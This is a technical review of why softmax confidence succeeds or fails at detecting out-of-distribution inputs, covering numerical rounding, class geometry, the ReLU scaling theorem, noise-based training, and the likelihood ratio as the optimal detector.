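| Transformer | BREEDS | 52.6 | 72.65 | 88.88 | 94.35 |
| Transformer | SVHN | 47.2 | 68.75 | 83.55 | 88.14 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 79.29 | 90.10 | 90.29 |
| Convolutional | SVHN | 17.3 | 89.59 | 92.81 | 92.87 |
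| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |

On CIFAR-10, the transformer lost nine points at the default 32-bit precision and more than 25 points at 16 bits. The classifier that lost points was the more accurate one, labeling 98.8 percent of the images correctly against 94.4 percent for the convolutional network. This makes sense because it was also more confident, so its largest logit exceeded the others by a wider margin.

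These AUROCs are for error detection on ordinary test images, with no OOD inputs. A tie removes at most half the credit for a pair, so a loss of nine points means that at least 18 percent of the pairs of a correct and a misclassified image were tied. It follows that at least 18 percent of the misclassified images were in such ties, most of them probably with an MSP of exactly 1. On CIFAR-100, 30 percent of the images rounded to 1 but the AUROC barely changed, presumably because hardly any of those images were misclassified.

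Jaeger and colleagues conclude that rounding affects every use of the MSP with such transformers, including published work on OOD detection. Rounding affects OOD detection by the same mechanism as it affects the detection of misclassified inputs, but the size of the effect may differ, because the MSP may round to 1 for more or fewer OOD inputs than misclassified ones.

A direct test of rounding in the softmax would keep the logits of ID and OOD inputs fixed and change only the precision of the softmax. The closest measurements change the precision of the whole model. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reports that the AUROC of the MSP for LLaMA-7B was 0.905 at 32 bits, 0.893 at 16 bits and 0.874 with 8-bit integers. But the AUROC of the energy score, which does not saturate at 1, fell even more, from 0.368 to 0.331 and 0.228, so much of the loss may come from changes in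 the logits. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), which has the same limitation, reports falls in AUROC of as much as 25 percent for vision-language models after reducing their weights to 4 bits and their activations to 8. There is good evidence that rounding in the softmax can worsen a ranking, but the size of its effect on OOD detection is still uncertain.

### Keeping the order

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax. This takes one line of code and adds little computation, because the network can still run in 32 bits. Some ties remain, since 1.9 percent of the transformer's MSPs on CIFAR-10 still rounded to 1. The conversion also cannot recover digits lost when the logits were saved in 16 bits.

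They also suggest dividing the logits by a temperature. At T = 2, for example, two inputs with leads of 20 and 25 get effective leads of 10 and 12.5, which give different scores in 32-bit arithmetic. With three or more classes, however, the new temperature may reorder other inputs, so the result is the AUROC of a somewhat different score. A very high temperature also brings back the rounding problem. With ten classes and T = 1,000, as in ODIN, all the scores lie close to 0.1, and a difference of one logit changes them by only about 0.0001. Ordinary 16-bit numbers near 0.1 are 0.00006 apart, so small differences between inputs are lost. It is safer to compute the top logit minus the mean logit directly.

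For the MSP at its original temperature, one can avoid the rounding by not computing the probability at all. Let m be the top logit minus the log-sum-exp of the *other* logits. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A larger m always means a larger MSP, so ranking the inputs by m gives the same order as ranking them by an MSP computed with unlimited digits. The two inputs in the example get scores of 25 and 20.

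Barron and colleagues use the same quantity to fix a rounding problem in classifier training software that makes part of the training signal vanish. They compute log MSP as −log(1 + exp(−m)), using a standard function that calculates log(1 + x) accurately for tiny x. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the usual 32-bit code returns a log-probability of zero, while theirs returns about −3 × 10⁻⁸. This works as a detection score as long as the user keeps the logarithm, because converting it back into a probability would again round the scores of the most confident inputs to 1.

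The maximum logit and the energy score do not have this ceiling, which gives them an advantage in some comparisons that is unrelated to the level of the logits. If either score beats the MSP on a very confident classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding may account for part of the difference. Repeating the test with m in place of the MSP would show how much.

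## Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, and when it rises

Logits tend to be closer together on OOD inputs. Temperature, rounding and the choice of score do not explain why, because they only change how a detector uses logits that the network has already computed. Ordinary training does not require this tendency either. The training loss depends only on labelled training inputs, so a network trained without airplanes can assign an airplane a 100 percent probability of being a cat without increasing its loss.

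*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) cites published results in which softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 75 to 99, and methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. It contrasts these results with statements from many researchers that softmax probabilities cannot reveal such inputs. The paper attributes the results to training, which spaces the classes evenly, and to deep networks' weak response to inputs without the features of any class. This explanation covers only image datasets unrelated to the training data, and excludes images designed to fool the network.

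### Where an unfamiliar input has to land

The classification layer receives only an input's features, which can be pictured as a point in feature space. The training inputs of each class form a cluster, and decision boundaries, where the top two logits are equal, run between the clusters. An OOD input is detected only if the classifier is more uncertain about it than about a chosen share of the training data, such as 95 percent. Pearce and colleagues call the set of points that meet this condition the valid OOD region. When uncertainty is measured with the MSP, this region lies along the decision boundaries.

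A classifier with two classes and two features, z₁ and z₂, might have logits z₁ and −z₁, so that z₂ has no effect. If 95 percent of training inputs have a z₁ above 2 or below −2, the valid OOD region is the strip between −2 and 2, where the MSP is below 0.982. An OOD input with features (1, 50) falls inside the strip and has an MSP of 0.88. An OOD input with features (8, 50) has an MSP above 0.999999, so the detector accepts it as in-distribution.

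If the second feature stays near zero in training, both points are far from every cluster. A detector that estimates the density of training points in feature space would flag both, while the MSP flags only the one near the boundary.

### Evenly spaced classes

The size of this region depends on how training arranges the classes. Each class's weights in the classification layer form a weight vector, and features that point in the same direction as this vector give the class a high logit. In the arrangement that Pearce and colleagues call optimal, all weight vectors have the same length, every pair is separated by the same angle, and the added constants are zero. Each class's features cluster tightly in the direction of its weight vector.

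The angle follows from symmetry. K evenly spread vectors of length 1 add up to zero, and the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1) cos θ, where θ is the angle between any two of them. Therefore

cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.

Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights. They assume that the classes are equally common, their clusters are bell-shaped and equally far from the origin, and there are at least K − 1 features. The loss falls as the correct logit increases relative to the others, so training pushes the clusters apart until none can move further from one neighbour without getting closer to another.

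Real networks come fairly close. In the networks Pearce and colleagues measured, the constants were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the angles were near the predicted value. The weight vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

Research on neural collapse describes nearly the same geometry. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the features of each class shrink towards their average late in training. These class averages become equally distant from the average of all features and as widely separated from each other as possible. The pattern starts to appear before training fully converges. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) adds that later theory confirms that this arrangement is a global minimum of the training loss under mild conditions.

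Unevenly spaced weight vectors can make the MSP misleading. Suppose three weight vectors point up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and right (1, 0), with none pointing down. Features of (1, 0) match "right" exactly and have an MSP of 0.665. Turning them to (0.9, −0.44) makes the match worse but raises the MSP to 0.700, mainly because the logit for "up" falls. With three evenly spaced weight vectors, turning the features away from the best-matching class always lowers the MSP, whether they turn towards another class or out of the plane of the weight vectors.

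Pearce and colleagues also tested whether spacing matters in practice. They fixed the softmax weights of a small convolutional network in various arrangements and trained the other layers on three of the MNIST digits. For OOD data, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. Every arrangement reached about 99.5 percent accuracy, but only evenly spaced weights and freely trained weights gave high AUROCs. This is good evidence that spacing affects detection separately from accuracy, though it comes from a very easy task with three classes and one OOD dataset.

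### The network as a filter

Spacing classes evenly is not enough to make confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a shallow network on points in a plane, and it also spaced its classes well but was highly confident about points far from the training data. They argue that such a network has nothing to filter out, because its features are simple transformations of the two input numbers.

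Training a deep image classifier favours features that separate the classes, and the later layers discard most other information. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when its input matches its weights. OOD images rarely contain the patterns that distinguish the training classes, so their features tend to be weak. When an OOD image does contain some of these patterns, they usually occur in combinations that no training class has.

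Both effects appear in the formula for a logit. If the bias terms are zero, a class's logit is the length of its weight vector times the length |z| of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Halving |z| halves every logit, which has the same effect as a softmax temperature of 2 and lowers the MSP however the class weight vectors are arranged.

For evenly spaced classes with weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues simplify the MSP to

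MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−|z| (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here |z| is the strength of the features and c is the cosine with the best-matching class. With ten classes:

| Feature strength, &#124;z&#124; | Best match, c | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Weaker features or a worse match alone leave the classifier at least 95 percent confident. Together they lower the MSP to 0.70.

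The formula is approximate because it assumes that the cosine with each of the other classes stays at −1/(K − 1). Evenly spaced weight vectors add up to zero, so the cosines must too, which means the assumption holds only when c is 1. For the last row of the table, the true MSP can be at most 0.64. Pearce and colleagues say they traded accuracy for readability, and the error does not change the general point.

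In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on several image datasets, OOD images tended to have weaker features and poorer matches than ID images. Depth also seems to help. As layers were added to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with the other dataset as OOD, accuracy soon levelled off but the AUROC improved significantly.

Pearce and colleagues searched for the random images that a network classifies with the highest confidence. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, each either black or white, and trained a network on them. They then drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million, which they round to 100 million) of the 2⁸¹ possible images at random and kept the five with the highest confidence for each digit. These images were noisy but had features that resembled the digits.

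The filter account predicts this result, but the search provides little evidence about OOD images with more structure. Hardly any random image contains an organised shape like a letter or a shoe, and 2²⁷ is a tiny fraction of 2⁸¹.

Dietterich and Guyer proposed a similar idea, the familiarity hypothesis, in 2022. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes it as the claim that detectors work mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. As evidence, the paper compares OOD images shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 photos with OOD images cropped to that size. Detection was better on the cropped images, which have fewer familiar features because cropping breaks up the objects. If the hypothesis is right, detectors will miss an OOD object that has enough familiar features, no matter how many new ones it has.

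### Features that shrink from layer to layer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found more generally that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards the best constant prediction a network could make without any input. For a classifier, that constant is the share of each class in the training data. The trend appeared across eight image and text datasets and three training losses.

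Kang and colleagues traced the fall in confidence through the layers of networks that received rotated digits and noisy photos. In the later layers, the features became weaker as the rotation or noise increased, because more of each feature vector lay in directions that barely affect the next layer's output. The network's output then depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds. When they set the features of a late layer to zero, these constants alone gave predictions close to each class's share of the training data.

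Suppose a classifier assigns each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training images. With ten equally common classes, its MSP is 0.1, but if one class makes up 90 percent of the images, its MSP is 0.9. A classifier trained on very unequal classes could therefore default to these shares on an OOD input and still have a high MSP.

The same paper includes a theorem about deep ReLU networks. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For two classes and inputs of length at most 1, training with very small steps makes each layer respond to nearly a single direction, so features outside that direction in any layer produce a small output. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that OOD inputs have features outside that direction because training never adapts the network to such inputs, but the theorem does not establish this.

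Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Digits altered to fool a classifier had stronger features than ordinary digits. In a network that estimates age from photos of faces, blur weakened the features, but speckled noise strengthened them and led to higher age estimates. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noisy images contained a familiar feature by accident.

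Other studies partly agree on where OOD inputs fall in feature space. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already observed that OOD inputs of limited size concentrate in one part of this space, and used the distance from that part's centre as a detection score. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network with two features placed SVHN images near the origin instead of spreading them along the decision boundaries. This refines Pearce and colleagues' account but is consistent with it, because if the added constants are zero, all the boundaries meet at the origin, where the MSP has its lowest possible value, 1/K.

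However, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that the link between weaker features and OOD inputs does not hold in general, and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In one large ImageNet model, feature strength varied widely between and within classes, so weak features in such a network may indicate a particular class as much as an unfamiliar input.

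### Scaling an input up

A well-known theorem seems to contradict all this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network as confident as one likes. The theorem has three premises:

- The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. This covers ordinary, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs, and the usual kinds of pooling.
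- No region's V has two identical rows, so no two logits change in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition.
- Inputs can be arbitrarily large.

For almost every input x, the MSP of αx then approaches 1 as α grows and the input moves in a straight line away from the origin.

1. The line eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot return to it, and there are only finitely many to pass through.
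2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Because the rows differ, one class has the largest vₖ · x for almost every x.
3. The lead of that class over each other class grows in proportion to α. The other classes' exponentials, relative to the top one, shrink to zero, and the MSP approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier's logits for an input x are 2x, x and 0. The MSP is 0.665 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10, so making the input larger is enough to raise confidence almost to 1.

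A higher temperature does not help, because a larger α cancels it out. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on training inputs. Far from all the bumps, every logit is close to zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities. High confidence far from the data therefore depends on how ReLU networks are built as well as on the softmax.

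The theorem is compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, whose own theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1. An input can be unfamiliar because it lacks the right patterns or because it has a very large length, and the same network may be unsure about the first kind of input and confident about the second.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's features to a standard size, can prevent this unlimited growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The proof assumes training on squared error, which is not the usual loss for classifiers.

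Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. For example, two logits of 10 and −10 give an MSP above 0.99999999. Transformers normally contain layer normalisation, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover them, but they may still be confident on OOD inputs.

### How much the limits on pixel values help

Pearce and colleagues reply that the theorem describes inputs that classifiers seldom receive, because pixel values have a maximum, and text and audio have limited ranges too. They also doubt whether a digit with magnified brightness should count as OOD. When an input has only two numbers, magnifying them is the obvious way to create an outlier, which may be why plots of such inputs have made the problem look worse than it is.

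Hein and colleagues say their theorem does not apply directly to images, but they tested whether the behaviour carries over. They took 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that brought the network's confidence to 99.9 percent. They then put the pixel values back into the permitted range of 0 to 1 and measured the confidence again.

| Training data | Median factor | Still above 95% confidence, in percent |
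|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8 |

Confidence stayed high on nearly all of these images, even though their pixel values were now valid. If values above 1 are set to 1, multiplying by 8.1 makes about 88 percent of the pixel values fully bright, leaving a mostly white image with scattered specks. High confidence can therefore persist when pixel values are limited, even though the proof no longer applies.

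On ordinary images, the same networks behaved as Pearce and colleagues would expect. The CIFAR-10 network's mean MSP was 95 percent on its own test images, 80 percent on SVHN and 76 percent on CIFAR-100. These OOD images and the specks both have valid pixel values, so pixel validity can't explain the difference. A more plausible reason is that the OOD datasets lack familiar features.

Unfamiliar inputs that receive high confidence are easy to find by searching for them. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to maximize confidence. The mean MSP reached 100 percent, and the AUROC fell to 3.5 for the CIFAR-10 network and to zero for the CIFAR-100 network, which means the altered noise images almost always ranked above the real photos.

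### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the network to give low confidence on noise. Half the images in each training step were noise, which they made from random pixels or by shuffling the pixels of training images, and then blurred. They added the logarithm of the MSP on these noise images to the loss, so training lowered the MSP and pushed the class probabilities towards being equal.

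A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first alters each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then lowers the confidence on the altered image. The table gives the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks, in percent.

| OOD data | Ordinary training | With noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
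| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |

Neither version made the classifier less accurate. Both solved the problem of plain noise, which is unsurprising because the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. Only ACET withstood the altered noise. The large gain on SVHN is more impressive, but neither version helped with CIFAR-100 or the classrooms, so training a network to be less confident on noise seems to help little with photos of unfamiliar things.

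The theorem still applies to the retrained networks. For CIFAR-10, scaling up noise still produced 99.9 percent confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After the pixel values were brought back into range, 3.4 percent of the images stayed above 95 percent confidence for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 50.2 percent for the SVHN network. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes training on stand-ins for OOD data (noise, mixed classes or unrelated datasets) as a widely adopted strategy.

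### Where the lost AUROC goes

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why softmax confidence falls short of an AUROC of 100, and found several causes besides saturation, in which scores round to 1. In extrapolation, an OOD input lands beyond the training clusters, where confidence is even higher than inside them. Ambiguous classes justifiably lower confidence on some ID inputs, which shrinks the region where OOD inputs can be detected. In feature overlap, an OOD input has the same features as an ID input, so no score computed from those features can separate them.

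One study trained ResNet-18 on each of five datasets, used the other four as OOD data, and analyzed detection errors using entropy instead of the MSP. Dividing the logits by 10, in case saturation was a problem, changed nothing. The study then replaced entropy with an estimate of the training data's density in feature space, which improved detection. It attributed the improvement to avoiding most of the errors caused by extrapolation and ambiguous classes, and the remaining shortfall to feature overlap.

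| Training data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 87.7 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

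The published table has two errors. It gives the overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7, but the correct value is 10.7, which equals 100 − 89.3 and is the only value that gives the printed mean of 7.4. The caption also gives saturation as the main cause of failure in these networks, although every entry for saturation is zero. The text of the paper correctly attributes most failures to feature overlap.

On average, overlap caused more of the loss than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, though this was true only of the three colour datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, overlap caused very little of the loss and the other causes accounted for most of it, so which problem deserves attention depends on the classifier's task.

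The overlap figure is also more of an upper limit than a measurement, because it includes any error in the density estimate. Pearce and colleagues tuned the estimate extensively to get the best AUROC, but it may still fit the features poorly. Even a perfect estimate of the ID density would not be the best possible score, which is the likelihood ratio and also depends on the OOD density.

Li and colleagues tested overlap more directly on four ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do, and tested it on other images from the same datasets. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD datasets from ImageNet. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a classifier with curved boundaries might do better.

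They also tested a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class cluster. Restricting it to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Finding those directions required OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The features may therefore still contain some of the information that Pearce and colleagues consider lost to overlap, but in a form that nobody can identify in advance.

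In some cases the overlap is obvious. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD data. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7. The MSP would have the same problem. Pearce and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which a network trained to recognise ankle boots and two other kinds of clothing consistently classified handwritten digits as boots with high confidence.

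### Richer features and tighter clusters

Pearce and colleagues repeated the analysis with EfficientNet-B1, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five smaller datasets: satellite images, colorectal cancer tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The mean AUROC was 99.0 for the MSP, 99.5 for entropy and 100.0 for the density estimate. Saturation reduced AUROC by 0.3 points, extrapolation and ambiguity reduced it by 0.2, and feature overlap had almost disappeared.

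They suggest that pre-training gives a network more varied features, which makes an OOD input less likely to match an ID input in all of them. The comparison with ResNet-18 doesn't show this, because the network, the image size and the datasets all changed. Telling satellite images from flowers is also much easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Their table of earlier results has a cleaner comparison, in which pre-training raised the AUROC of softmax confidence for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 91.8 to 95.7, a much smaller gain than in the ResNet-18 comparison.

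If varied features help, the tight clusters of the optimal arrangement could both help and hurt OOD detection. They leave more room between the classes for OOD inputs to land in, but a network that discards the differences between members of a class may also discard whatever would have set an OOD input apart. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that an extra training term that pulls each class's features together made OOD detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse compresses the features so severely that the model can't detect simple geometric structures. Both papers propose detectors that use the features directly, so their results are weaker evidence about the MSP, which ignores most of that information.

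## Uncertainty about the label and membership of the distribution

Pearce and colleagues listed feature overlap as one of several reasons why softmax confidence misses OOD inputs. Li and colleagues object more generally that the MSP measures uncertainty about the label, not the probability that an input comes from another distribution. A shorter version of their paper, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper.

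### The argument in steps

1. The MSP measures how sure a classifier is about which of its known classes an input belongs to. A low MSP means high label uncertainty.
2. The aim of OOD detection is to find out whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data.
3. Label uncertainty and origin can come apart in both directions. A familiar input may fit two classes equally well, and an unfamiliar input may have the features of a single class.
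4. Some detection errors therefore remain, whatever score someone computes from the same classifier.

The last step needs more support than the others, because ambiguous ID inputs and confidently labelled OOD inputs show only that the MSP can fail. A different score might still succeed. An error is irreducible only if the classifier computes nearly the same features or logits for ID and OOD inputs.

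Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled plainly visible dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs covered the same range as on real trucks. They conclude that no score based on uncertainty could tell the two apart. This conclusion holds for the MSP and for entropy, which ranks inputs the same way as the MSP when there are two classes, but the maximum logit and the energy score might do better or worse.

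### A correct classifier with an AUROC of 0.4

A classifier can have the right probability for every ID input and still rank OOD inputs above most of them. Suppose that 40 percent of the ID inputs are clear and the other 60 percent are truly ambiguous, like a scrawled digit that more than one reader would take for a 9. The classifier's probabilities are correct for both kinds:

| Inputs | MSP | Share the classifier gets right |
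|---|---|---|
| clear ID inputs (40% of ID) | 0.99 | 99% |
| ambiguous ID inputs (60% of ID) | 0.55 | 55% |
| OOD inputs | 0.95 | none, since no known class is correct |

Only clear ID inputs score higher than OOD inputs, so the AUROC is 0.4. Accepting 95 percent of ID inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0.55, which also accepts every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100 percent.

The classifier labels 72.6 percent of ID inputs correctly. No classifier could do better, because the remaining errors come from the ambiguity of the inputs, so more training would not help. The maximum softmax probability of 0.95 on OOD inputs doesn't count against the classifier's calibration on ID data, which is measured only on ID inputs.

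Rejecting every input that scores between 0.9 and 0.98 would work perfectly here. But nobody would choose this rule without knowing what the OOD inputs score, and a different set of OOD inputs might score 0.55. If the OOD inputs had the same logits as the clear ID inputs, no rule that uses only the logits could separate them.

### The best possible score

The best possible score is the likelihood ratio. With p_ID(x) and p_OOD(x) for the densities of an input x under the two distributions, it is

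r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

and a detector should reject the inputs with the highest ratios first. Suppose all inputs fall into four groups:

| Group | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 0.125 |
| B | 50% | 15% | 0.3 |
| C | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| D | 2% | 50% | 25 |

A user who can reject up to 10 percent of ID inputs does best by rejecting groups C and D, which contain 80 percent of the OOD inputs. If the user instead kept group C and rejected the same number of ID inputs from group B, those rejections would catch 2.4 percent of the OOD inputs rather than 30 percent.

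The proof of the general result, known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, uses the same kind of exchange. Let R be the set of inputs whose ratio exceeds some threshold t, and let S be any other set that contains the same share of ID inputs. The inputs only in R and the inputs only in S then contain equal shares of the ID inputs; call this share e. Every input only in R has a ratio above t, so together these inputs make up at least t × e of the OOD inputs. Every input only in S has a ratio of at most t, so together these make up at most t × e. Rejecting R therefore catches at least as many OOD inputs as rejecting S.

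Because this holds at every threshold, the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. If ID is the positive class, the score is 1/r(x), which reverses the order.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the probability that an input is ID gives the same ranking. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, then

P(ID | x) = 1 / (1 + r(x) × π/(1 − π))

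This probability falls as r(x) rises, whatever the value of π.

Estimating p_ID alone is not enough for optimal OOD detection. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of OOD to ID density is exp(2x − 2), so the best detector rejects the largest numbers first. A detector that uses the exact ID density rejects the numbers farthest from 0 first, including −3, which is almost certainly ID. Its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio. An incorrect ID model centred far below 0 would rank inputs almost exactly as the ratio does.

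Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that if p_OOD is the same for every input, ranking by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by the ID density, so a density score is ideal for telling ID inputs from uniform noise. But photos of unfamiliar objects are very different from uniform noise, so the density alone may not detect them well. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a fix for failed density scores.

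### Why class probabilities do not give the ratio

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class k for an ID input x is

p(k | x) = p(x | k) p(k) / p_ID(x)

where p(x | k) is the density of x within class k, p(k) is the share of that class, and p_ID(x) is the sum of p(x | j) p(j) over all classes j. If the density of x within every class were a hundred times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction would both shrink by that factor, and the class probabilities would stay the same.

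For example, suppose a classifier is trained on photos of cats and dogs, which are equally common. One photo has a density of 0.3 among cats and 0.1 among dogs, and another has 0.003 and 0.001. Both have a 75 percent probability of being a cat, but the second kind of photo is a hundred times rarer in the training distribution. The factor of 100 cancels in the class probabilities, just as a constant added to every logit does. The other half of the ratio, p_OOD, is missing too, because a classifier trained only on ID data has no information about it.

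Labels can influence detection even when they are irrelevant to the ratio, which compares two collections of images and does not change when the images are relabelled. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, found that detection depended heavily on which labels the classifier had learned. Networks trained to recognise the scanner consistently detected OOD images better than networks trained on three other tasks, both when the images came from different scanners and, more surprisingly, when they showed unfamiliar anatomy. Networks trained to recognise the anatomical plane, the task that matters most in the clinic, were almost never the best detectors.

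### Uncertainty methods that succeed at one task and fail at another

If uncertainty about an input's label and its membership of the distribution were nearly the same, a method that estimates one well should also estimate the other well. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with fourteen methods for estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and several Bayesian methods.

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The share of people who chose each class serves as the true probability of that class. These probabilities make it possible to measure a classifier's excess error, or regret, on an image, which is its expected error minus that of the best possible prediction. If half of the people say "cat" and half say "dog", a classifier that gives each of those two classes a probability of 0.5 has a large expected error but no excess error.

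Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they identified images with a high excess error, and then by their AUROC for OOD detection. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings were stable. Two repetitions of the excess-error ranking with different random starts correlated at 0.93, and the AUROC rankings for near-OOD and far-OOD data correlated at 0.92.

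These figures are imprecise because a correlation across only fourteen methods has a standard error of nearly 0.3. The result also varied with the data and the definition of error. The correlations above for CIFAR-10H use the logarithmic loss, and two other losses gave correlations from 0.22 to 0.53. On photos of faces with many guesses of each person's age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. In a group of eight other datasets, the median correlation among those with stable rankings was 0.21. On some datasets, the methods that do best at one goal clearly differ from those that do best at the other, but the two goals are sometimes related.

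The experiment also concerns each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty rather than the MSP. Paplhám and colleagues cite the claim by Li and colleagues that the goals differ. The experiment supports that claim but does not show how often the MSP fails.

### Ambiguous photos and confident textures

For more direct evidence, Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ID images with high label uncertainty. A photo of a desk in ImageNet may also show a keyboard and a mouse, which are classes of their own, so several labels can be right. They compared these multi-label photos with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photos from classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection that do not overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. Four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and one much larger pre-trained network were less certain about the multi-label photos than about other ID photos. The AUROC for separating multi-label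 photos from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

This supports the argument, but the effect is milder than in the invented example, where every ambiguous ID input scored below every OOD input. The real multi-label photos still scored above the OOD photos slightly more often than not. These multi-label photos are also only part of the ID data, so the AUROC for all of ImageNet is higher.

Li and colleagues showed the opposite failure with the "striped" category of Textures, a collection of close-up photos of surfaces and patterns. The networks' confidence was as high on striped patterns as on ID photos, and every score based on the logits performed close to chance. This is probably because ImageNet contains zebras and tigers, for which stripes are good evidence. The category is a hand-picked failure, though, and detection was better on Textures as a whole.

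A broader test used 14 networks, trained or pre-trained in various ways, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist (photos of plants and animals) as the OOD data. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID images, the MSP accepted 66.5 percent of OOD images on average. The averages for the maximum logit, entropy and the energy score were also above 60 percent. On ImageNet-OOD, the share accepted by the MSP ranged from 83 percent for ResNet-18 to 56 percent for the largest network.

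These error rates are high, but random scores would give 95 percent, so the MSP does carry information. Some of its errors can be avoided by computing a different score from the same logits. In the published results for Textures, the average error rate is 60 percent for the MSP and 49 percent for the maximum logit on the same networks.

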